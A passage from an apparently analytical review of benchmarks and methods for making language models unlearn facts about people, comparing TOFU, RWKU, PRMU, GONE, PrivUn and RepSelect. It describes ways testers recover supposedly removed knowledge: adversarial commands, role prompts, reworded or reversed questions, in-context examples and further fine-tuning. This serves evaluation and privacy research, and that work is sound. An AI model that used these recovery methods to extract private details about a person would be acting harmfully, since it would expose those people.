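| Gradient ascent | 0.174 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.232 | 0.186 |
| Gradient difference | 0.360 | 0.118 | 0.395 | 0.445 | 0.372 | 0.278 |
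| KL penalty | 0.243 | 0.101 | 0.213 | 0.425 | 0.111 | 0.180 |
| Refusal training | 0.298 | 0.277 | 0.515 | 0.508 | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| NPO with retain set | 0.525 | 0.088 | 0.323 | 0.530 | 0.297 | 0.500 |

NPO had the best forget quality with the complete set and the worst with the constructed one. Its forget quality also fell sharply on Phi-1.5, from 0.510 with the complete set to 0.079 with the constructed one. The score before unlearning was 0.066. Gradient ascent fell from 0.524 to 0.063 on the same model, so with the constructed set it made no improvement by this measure. A method's score on a complete list of facts is therefore a poor predictor of how it would do on a real request.

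Even the constructed-set results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Ma and colleagues report each method at the point in training where forget quality first peaked. Finding that point requires a retain model, which a company removing a real person would not have.

Low ROUGE scores on the target can also come from damage to the whole model. With the constructed set, gradient ascent lowered Llama 2's score on the target to 0.186, but it also lowered the score on other invented authors from 0.984 to 0.567. NPO lowered the score on those other authors only to 0.759, but it removed less knowledge of the target.

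Judged by ROUGE alone, the model would seem to have forgotten the author after refusal training. With the complete set, ROUGE fell from 0.979 to 0.015 because the model now answered that it did not know. But it still ranked the right answer first among six for 51.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 65.5 per cent before. The training had made a refusal the most probable reply and left the ranking of the other answers mostly intact.

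The scores for what the model retains can mislead too. TOFU summarises them as model utility, a harmonic mean of nine scores, which drops sharply if any of them is near zero. Ma and colleagues calculated it from trivia questions, real authors and world facts. Under refusal training it rose from 0.635 to 0.721, while ROUGE on other invented authors fell from 0.984 to 0.080 because the model had begun refusing questions about nearly all of them. None of the nine scores covered those authors. Maini and colleagues' original version of model utility includes them, so it would have reflected the loss.

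### Invented authors or famous people

TOFU is precise, but a model may store an author learned in a few minutes of fine-tuning differently from a person who appeared throughout its original training. Ma and colleagues compared the two on Llama 2 7B by removing 20 invented authors and, separately, 20 celebrities, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. Removing celebrities reduced knowledge about other celebrities about as much as other general knowledge. When they removed invented authors, three of the five methods (gradient difference, the KL penalty and refusal training) damaged knowledge about the other invented authors considerably more than knowledge from the original training.

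Ma and colleagues conclude that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more fragile. If so, TOFU probably makes removal look easier than it is and exaggerates the harm to similar people. Another possible explanation is that the invented authors were unusually hard to separate from one another because they all came from one dataset with near-identical question formats.

RWKU avoids this problem by using people the models have already learned about. Jin and colleagues checked this by measuring how well Phi-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 could reproduce these people's Wikipedia descriptions. The models reproduced them better than descriptions from little-read pages or pages too recent to be in their training data.

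Ma and colleagues object that RWKU tests selected facts instead of the whole person. They are partly right, since RWKU has only about 66 forget probes per person. A model could fail all of them and still know a great deal about that person, so RWKU cannot show that a removal was complete. It can still reveal a failed removal, because the unlearning method is given only the person's name and not the probes, which therefore have a fair chance of catching facts the method missed.

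Testing on famous people also has a drawback. Maini and colleagues expect requests to come mainly from private individuals who appear in a handful of documents, and they designed TOFU to imitate someone with a single Wikipedia article. Neither benchmark tests the case that matters most for privacy law, a little-known real person whom the model learned about in its original training.

RWKU's averages also combine question types on which a method can perform very differently. Refusal training gave Llama 3 8B a respectable overall forget score of 33.1, but the score fell much further on direct questions (from 76.4 to 13.4) than on fill-in-the-blank sentences (from 85.9 to 72.7). The model had learned to refuse questions but would still complete a sentence with the same fact.

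### Membership inference and mixed averages

Membership inference tries to detect whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It could reveal traces of a person that the test questions don't cover. RWKU's main version of this test uses the model's loss, which is higher on text the model predicts less well. After unlearning, the loss should be much higher on passages about the person than on unrelated passages.

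| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Loss on passages about the person | Loss on unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 226.7 | 230.4 |
| Instruction to forget | 247.1 | 258.4 |
| Refusal training | 222.7 | 226.6 |
| NPO | 278.9 | 263.2 |
| Gradient ascent, self-written text | 258.6 | 231.0 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia text | 1,640.9 | 766.2 |

The result for refusal training confirms that the model still predicts text about the person as well as before. The other rows are harder to interpret. The instruction raised both losses without changing any weights. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text more than tripled the loss on unrelated passages, which points to general damage. A loss of 1,640.9 is probably far above that of a model that had never read about the person, so a higher loss doesn't always mean better unlearning.

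RWKU's five measures of general ability use different scales, which is a problem when they are averaged. General knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and trivia are percentages. Fluency measures how varied the model's word sequences are, and it was 705.8 for Llama 3 8B before unlearning. A plain average of that model's five scores is 180.8, and nearly four fifths of it comes from fluency.

Averaging fluency with the four percentages can reverse the order of two methods. Steering damaged the trivia score and cut the reasoning score from 42.3 to 26.3, but its fluency stayed at 703.7, so its average is 170.1. Refusal training kept all four percentages close to or above their starting values, but its replies were less varied, with a fluency score of 588.1, so its average is 157.8. Without fluency, refusal training averages 50.3 and steering 36.7.

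### Damage beyond the neighbours

Unlearning usually harms related knowledge more than distant knowledge. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove ten invented authors from Llama 2 7B, the model's knowledge of the other invented authors declined most, its knowledge of real authors declined less, and its knowledge of world facts hardly declined at all. *PreUnlearn* (2026) uses a similar range from related to distant knowledge and tries to predict the damage. Similarity in meaning between the forget set and the test questions was one of the better predictors, and this was consistent across unlearning methods.

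RWKU picks its neighbours from Wikipedia links and filters them by popularity, so they are mostly well-known subjects with a documented connection to the person. This tends to exclude obscure relatives and colleagues, as well as anything that the model stores in a similar way but that Wikipedia editors would not link.

Li, Zhu and colleagues found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) that this last kind of damage can be severe. A model has to represent more things than it has dimensions, so its internal representations of different entities overlap, which is called knowledge superposition. An update that removes one entity can therefore damage another whose representation overlaps with it.

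The experiments used gradient ascent and NPO on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The entities at risk were general subjects, medical terms and demographic groups. Questions about each entity covered what it was, what category it belonged to and what people associate with it. A larger Qwen model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

When the removed entities overlapped strongly with those at risk, the score for the at-risk entities fell by 0.331 on average, and the score for a set of unrelated entities fell by 0.082. After random removal requests of the same size, the scores fell by only 0.052 and 0.027. The worst case was Llama's score for knowledge of demographic groups, which fell from 0.850 to 0.281 under gradient ascent. In another example, the damaged model answered "What is Nintendo?" by repeating the word "known".

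It was hard to tell from their names that the entities overlapped. On scales from 0 to 1, the names' average similarity was 0.072 in spelling and 0.657 in meaning. Among the general subjects, however, the figures were 0.263 and 0.739, so a person would probably notice that some of those pairs were related. The comparison with random requests is also incomplete, because the researchers matched the number of entities removed but not how thoroughly the model forgot them. For ordinary requests, the random figure of 0.052 is the better estimate of the damage.

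Li and colleagues propose a protection that leaves the unlearning method unchanged. Beforehand, the company checks which entities on a protected list overlap with the request. Afterwards, it retrains the model on the affected ones while continuing gradient ascent on the entities it was asked to remove, and pushes the two sets of representations apart. To avoid bringing back the removed entities, it also adjusts the update. If g_V is the gradient for restoring the protected entity and g_U the gradient for restoring the removed one, the adjusted gradient is

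g_V − max(0, ⟨g_V, g_U⟩ / ‖g_U‖²) · g_U

This subtracts whatever part of g_V would also restore the removed entity.

On Llama, the protection raised the average score for protected entities from 0.42 to 0.78, close to the original 0.84. But it also raised the score for the entities meant to be forgotten, from 0.40 to 0.56, compared with 0.81 before unlearning. A company that used it would partly undo the removals it had promised, and would need to know in advance which entities to protect.

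### People in text and images

Many current models read images as well as text, so a photograph may bring out facts about a person that a written question does not. *PRMU* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests for this. It covers 1,080 public figures of varying fame, from 74 countries, with 50,649 text probes and 41,303 image probes. As in RWKU, the probes cover only facts that one reference model, here Qwen2.5-VL 32B, could already recall. The unlearning method receives the person's name and a photograph.

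PRMU chooses neighbours by similarity instead of Wikipedia links. Each candidate gets one point for sharing the target's occupation and one for sharing their nationality. The score loses up to one point for the difference in birth year and up to one for the difference in popularity, and gains up to one for visual resemblance. A compatriot in the same profession who loses 0.1 for birth year and 0.2 for popularity and gains 0.6 for resemblance would score 1 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 2.3. The five highest scorers become the neighbours. This method can find people who aren't linked to the target, but it would often miss a spouse or business partner in another field.

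The table shows ROUGE-L recall on open questions after removing 150 people at once from Qwen3-VL 8B. Chen and colleagues developed the last method, SGPE, which edits the weights directly but applies the edit only when the input resembles one of the targets.

| Method | Targets, text | Targets, image | Neighbours, text | Neighbours, image | Others, text | Others, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
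| Before unlearning | 0.777 | 0.647 | 0.752 | 0.596 | 0.763 | 0.629 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.585 | 0.483 | 0.600 | 0.499 |
| NPO | 0.618 | 0.519 | 0.601 | 0.503 | 0.612 | 0.522 |
| SGPE | 0.399 | 0.368 | 0.578 | 0.346 | 0.605 | 0.352 |

Gradient ascent and NPO were barely selective. Gradient ascent lowered the text score by 0.184 for the targets, 0.167 for their neighbours and 0.163 for unrelated people. These results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, who report that neighbours are affected much more than unrelated people. SGPE was far more selective on text questions, but on image questions it lowered scores about as much for everyone else as for the targets.

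Multiple-choice questions again showed less forgetting. After gradient ascent, the model gave worse answers about the targets in its own words, but it still chose the right option 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent before.

Chen and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that removing more people at once causes more interference. After gradient ascent on 50, 100 and 150 people, the targets' text scores were almost identical (0.597, 0.595 and 0.593), as were the neighbours' (0.602, 0.583 and 0.585). Scores fell further in the largest batch mostly because they started higher.

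Results on the older Qwen2.5-VL 7B show most clearly why tests should include images. SGPE cut the targets' score on text questions from 0.606 to 0.119, which looks like successful removal, but with a photograph in the prompt, the score fell only from 0.528 to 0.414.

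## Getting the removed knowledge back

A supposedly removed fact can reappear because the unlearning never took it out of the weights, because the tester's own material taught it to the model again, or because the model worked it out from other facts. To check, testers can run the same test on a model that never learned about the person. If that model produces the fact just as quickly, the recovery is weak evidence about whether the unlearning worked.

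### The Harry Potter model

Eldan and Russinovich made one of the earliest attempts to remove a whole subject in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They trained a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat further on the Harry Potter books, so that words tied to the books became more probable in the copy than in the original. They then lowered the probability of those words. In the simplified form that later benchmarks use, the new distribution over the next word is

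p_new = p_original − α(p_copy − p_original)

Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.5 as the name of Harry's best friend, and the copy gives it 0.9. With α = 1, the new value is 0.5 − (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.1. If "Tom" falls from 0.10 in the original to 0.02 in the copy, its new value is 0.18, so the model should now prefer "Tom". Eldan and Russinovich also had GPT-4 list names and phrases specific to the series, and replaced them with ordinary ones. They then fine-tuned the original model on the altered predictions.

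On 300 prompts about Harry Potter, the unlearned model showed almost no familiarity with the books, and its scores on common benchmarks barely changed. But later tests found that much of the knowledge remained. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), Shi, Ajith and colleagues used the probabilities the model assigned to the least likely words in passages and questions to pick out those that seemed to remain in its memory. The model could still complete some of the passages and answer some of the questions. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues confirmed the low familiarity score, but found that the model answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original did.

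Nobody has a version of Llama 2 trained without text about Harry Potter, so the exact amount of knowledge left is unknown. But a plain question gives the model little new information, so the correct answers probably came from knowledge that the unlearning didn't remove.

### Changing the question

RWKU has nine kinds of adversarial question. Some add a command before the question, an encouraging phrase after it, or a role such as historian, to push the model to answer. Others add background information, an example question with its answer, or a list of options, to help it answer. The rest use an alias or synonym, are asked in French, German or Spanish, or reverse the question so that the person is the answer.

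The table shows how much of the right answer Llama 3 8B Instruct reproduced (ROUGE-L recall, out of 100).

| Method | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Fill-in-the-blank sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.4 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| Instruction to forget | 1.9 | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| Steering | 33.6 | 37.8 | 29.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 | 39.1 |
| DPO | 38.5 | 41.6 | 46.3 |
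| NPO | 21.0 | 24.8 | 33.4 |
| Refusal training | 13.4 | 22.8 | 72.7 |

Before unlearning, the model did about as well on adversarial questions as on direct ones. After gradient ascent, it scored 15 points higher on the adversarial questions. The gap was much smaller after NPO. Refusal training held up fairly well against adversarial questions, although it was weak on fill-in-the-blank sentences.

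Jin and colleagues found that commands, encouraging phrases, multiple choice and reversed questions were the most effective of the nine. Multiple choice is weaker evidence than the others because a model with no knowledge of the person would guess some answers correctly. After gradient ascent, the smaller Phi-3 Mini scored 14.3 on direct questions and 26.3 on adversarial ones, but it had also scored higher on the adversarial questions before unlearning (47.4 on direct questions and 55.8 on adversarial ones). Both scores fell by about 30 points, so the adversarial questions did not undo much of the forgetting.

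Reversed questions are a particular problem for methods that depend on the person's name. CAE, the editing method in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, changes what the model retrieves at the last token of the name. A question that describes Jackie Chan without naming him doesn't contain that token, so the edit may have no effect.

Rewording alone seems to be a weaker test. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduced UGBench, a benchmark that checks whether unlearning carries over to reworded questions and related facts. One experiment removed ten TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B. After gradient ascent, ROUGE-L recall was 73.2 on the original questions and 46.0 on reworded ones. A model that had never learned about these authors scored 39.6 and 35.8. All 13 existing methods scored lower on the reworded questions than on the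 originals, so rewording did not bring the facts back.

Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning generalises poorly, because most methods left the probability of the right answer to reworded questions well above the never-trained model's. The average was 60.2 per cent after gradient ascent and 12.3 per cent in the never-trained model. But after gradient ascent the average was still 83.4 per cent on the original questions, so the main problem was that the method had removed little knowledge. The researchers had adjusted the learning rates to keep the models' general ability similar, which may have made the unlearning mild.

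They also tested whether models could still give the right answer in other words. After they removed two authors, the probability of a reworded answer was 9.5 per cent with gradient ascent and 17.5 per cent with a method that trains the model to refuse. Their own method, PERMU, only lowered it to 9.1 per cent. PERMU adds noise to the most sensitive words in a question and trains the model on its confused output. It is hard to say whether 9 per cent is high without the same figure for a model never trained on the two authors.

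### Working a fact out from others

A model may also reach a removed fact through facts it kept. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) tested this in *GONE* by removing single Wikidata facts, rather than whole people, from a model. They trained only on direct questions, then tested the model with reworded questions, reversed questions, and questions that take two or three steps, such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's country. They kept only questions the model could answer before unlearning.

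The table gives ROUGE-L recall, so lower is better except in the last column. (GONE's own score is one minus recall.) NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' method, combines NPO with training on up to ten related facts that the model should keep.

| Model and method | Direct | Reworded | Reversed | Several steps | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.926 | 0.894 | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.728 |
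| Gradient ascent | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.764 | 0.845 | 0.746 |
| NPO | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.791 | 0.594 | 0.938 |
| NEDS | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.636 | 0.418 | 0.653 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.678 | 0.222 | 0.834 |
| NPO | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.270 | 0.002 | 0.717 |
| NEDS | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.438 | 0.001 | 0.839 |

The reversed questions gave the clearest result. On Mistral, gradient ascent removed nearly all the knowledge that direct questions could elicit, but the model answered reversed questions slightly better than before. It probably recalled these answers rather than inferring them. A model can store a fact separately in each direction, and training it to forget one may leave the other in place.

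Scores on the multi-step questions are harder to interpret. One of Dahal and colleagues' examples concerns the fact that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, and the question is which physicist who developed relativity won one. A model that had never learned about Einstein's prize could still answer correctly, because the mention of relativity identifies him. GONE has no comparison model that was never trained on the facts, so its scores don't show whether a model recovered a fact or answered without it. Some scores may also reflect phrasing as well as knowledge, since NPO raised Llama's score on the facts it was supposed to keep from 0.728 to 0.938.

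Removing a whole person from a model should leave fewer clues than removing one fact, but some will always remain. If a company removes Prince Charles and keeps Prince William, the model may still know who William's father is. Wang and colleagues would count that as a failure to forget Charles, but deleting the fact would also erase part of what the model should know about William.

### Examples in the prompt and further training

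A tester who can write longer prompts can include examples of the kind of answer they want. One with the weights or access to a fine-tuning service can train the model further. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both in *PrivUn*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on news articles and personal details from the emails of Enron, an American energy company whose correspondence a regulator had made public. They also trained another copy on the news alone, which gave them a comparison that most tests lack. They asked for a named person's details, such as an email address.

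The unlearning methods received 20 per cent of the personal records. To recover them, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 50 examples, for either three or ten passes. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered with the correct detail. RMU pushes the model's internal representation of the forget set in a random direction.

| Model | Direct question | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | Passes |
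|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 | 3 |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 3 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 3 |
| Harry Potter method | 1.6 | 22.7 | 66.7 | 3 |
| Refusal training | 16.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 | 3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 | 10 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 | 10 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 10 |

NPO looks successful before the fine-tuning, but afterwards the model gives 56.8 per cent of the details, almost as many as the original model after the same fine-tuning. The never-trained model gives 13.1 per cent, perhaps because work email addresses are easy to guess from a name. The difference of about 44 points is good evidence that NPO left most of the knowledge in the weights and that the fine-tuning mainly made the model use it again. The comparison is less exact for gradient ascent, DPO and RMU because they got ten passes instead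 of three.

With examples in the prompt, the NPO model scores 0.2 per cent, well below the never-trained model's 5.0 per cent. This low score is a sign of suppression as much as of forgetting, because NPO trained the model to avoid even the answers that an uninformed model would sometimes guess.

Examples alone were enough to recover the knowledge removed by DPO and the Harry Potter method. No attempt recovered what RMU had removed, but the model's score on questions about the news fell from 27.4 to 8.4, so it had also lost much of its ability to answer other questions.

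Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with 424 questions about the birthplaces and birth dates of TOFU's invented authors. After NPO and then fine-tuning, the model gave 38.1 per cent of the removed details, compared with 2.1 per cent for a model never trained on them. With gradient ascent instead of NPO, the figure was 26.2 per cent. The model had originally learned all these details through fine-tuning, so results for real people could be worse.

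How well unlearning withstands example questions varies between experiments. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) used NPO to remove biology knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B. Five example questions with answers then raised the model's score on the test questions from 0.139 to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517. The examples did not include any of the test questions, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model all those answers.

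### Where the knowledge remains

Several experiments suggest that unlearning mostly changes a model's later layers. Chen and colleagues compared internal representations before and after NPO. Their similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28 and then dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues measured how highly the first word of the right answer ranked at each layer after gradient ascent. The word rose quickly in rank in the middle layers, but it also ranked high in the final layers, so in this case the knowledge was hardly hidden.

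Jin and colleagues tried changing only four consecutive layers of Llama 3 8B at a time. Changing early layers worked best and did little harm to neighbouring knowledge. They suggest that early layers store more facts, or that the training distorts the meaning of words linked to the person. If the training only distorts those meanings, the facts could survive in later layers, and the model might still recall them when a question avoids those words.

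To reach deeper layers without RMU's damage, Chen and colleagues trained the model to match the internal representations it had before it saw the emails. After fine-tuning, the model gave 34.1 per cent of the removed details, and its score on news questions was unharmed. The method needs a copy of the model from before it learned the private data, which a company does not have if the model learned about the person in its original training.

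They also found that the choice of records mattered. Gradient ascent on the 10 per cent of records whose gradients were closest to the average held recovery to 32.2 per cent, about as well as gradient ascent on a random half. In this data, forgetting spread between records with similar gradients (a correlation of 0.73) and had no relation to who had emailed whom (−0.05). So a company that uses a person's social connections to choose which records to unlearn might choose badly.

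### Can unlearning resist further training?

Fifteen of the 19 methods tested in PrivUn had a gap of more than 50 points between their results on direct questions and their results after fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues call shallow forgetting a fundamental limitation of current methods. RepSelect is the strongest attempt so far to fix this. Sondej and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes the same directions in the model that fine-tuning restores.

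They measured this on biology data with Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the forget set through the model and found the main directions along which one layer's activations vary. The 50 strongest directions also accounted for 36.4 per cent of the variation on ordinary biology text. These directions corresponded to common words and broad topics such as viruses, while weaker ones responded to narrow details. When they simulated relearning, 34 per cent of the weight change within the analysed directions fell in the top 50. The share was 33 to 41 per cent for ordinary unlearning methods and about 6 per cent for RepSelect.

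RepSelect therefore keeps its changes away from the strongest directions:

1. It trains a small temporary adapter on the forget set, to bring out knowledge that the model might not show by default.
2. It adds up the gradients that would make the forget set less likely, without yet changing the model.
3. It finds the 512 strongest directions in this total and shrinks the update along each one.
4. It applies the result in a single step and discards the adapter.

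For an activation a, the shrinking works as follows:

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λ_i) ⟨a, v_i⟩ v_i

Here v_i is one of the 512 directions, λ_i is its strength, and λ_min is the strength of the weakest. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its original component. RepSelect does the same to the output side of the gradient.

The table shows the average probability per token, in per cent, of the right answer to the biology questions. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text had changed by a fixed amount.

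| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after unlearning | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| After fine-tuning on related facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| After fine-tuning on general biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| After rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| After rounding the weights to 8 bits | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |

Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to make it smaller, can cancel the slight weight changes that unlearning relies on, but it did not bring the knowledge back here. Sondej and colleagues also tried an attack designed against RepSelect. It trained the model only along the weaker directions and recovered less (2.7 per cent) than ordinary fine-tuning.

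Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the probability of the right answer after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five rival methods. In the biology test above, the drop was 13.0 points for RepSelect and 2.0 for NPO, a ratio of 6.5. The ratio is large partly because NPO had removed little before relearning began. A limit on damage is reasonable, but under this one the test measures how little NPO can remove safely more than how quickly relearning reverses its effects.

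For RWKU, one of the five datasets, Sondej and colleagues removed knowledge of ten famous people together, using 801 passages about them, and then fine-tuned the model on a random 400 of those passages. They tested it on 164 separate fill-in-the-blank sentences. RepSelect did better than the other methods on all three models, but it did not remove all knowledge of the people. In a follow-up on Qwen 3.5 9B without the temporary adapter, the right answers had an average probability per token after relearning of 37.5 per cent with one version of the method and 23.8 per cent with another, which Sondej and colleagues now recommend. For a three-token answer, 23.8 per cent per token would be about 1.3 per cent for the whole answer.

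Some of that probability may be newly learned, since the 400 passages could contain facts that the test sentences cover. A model with no training on text about these ten people would also learn something from the passages, and without such a model for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 23.8 per cent survived the unlearning. The limit on damage was based on ordinary Wikipedia text, which might not reveal lost knowledge about the people's relatives and colleagues. RepSelect also started from passages supplied by the benchmark, so its resistance to relearning has not been tested with a forget set built from a name alone.
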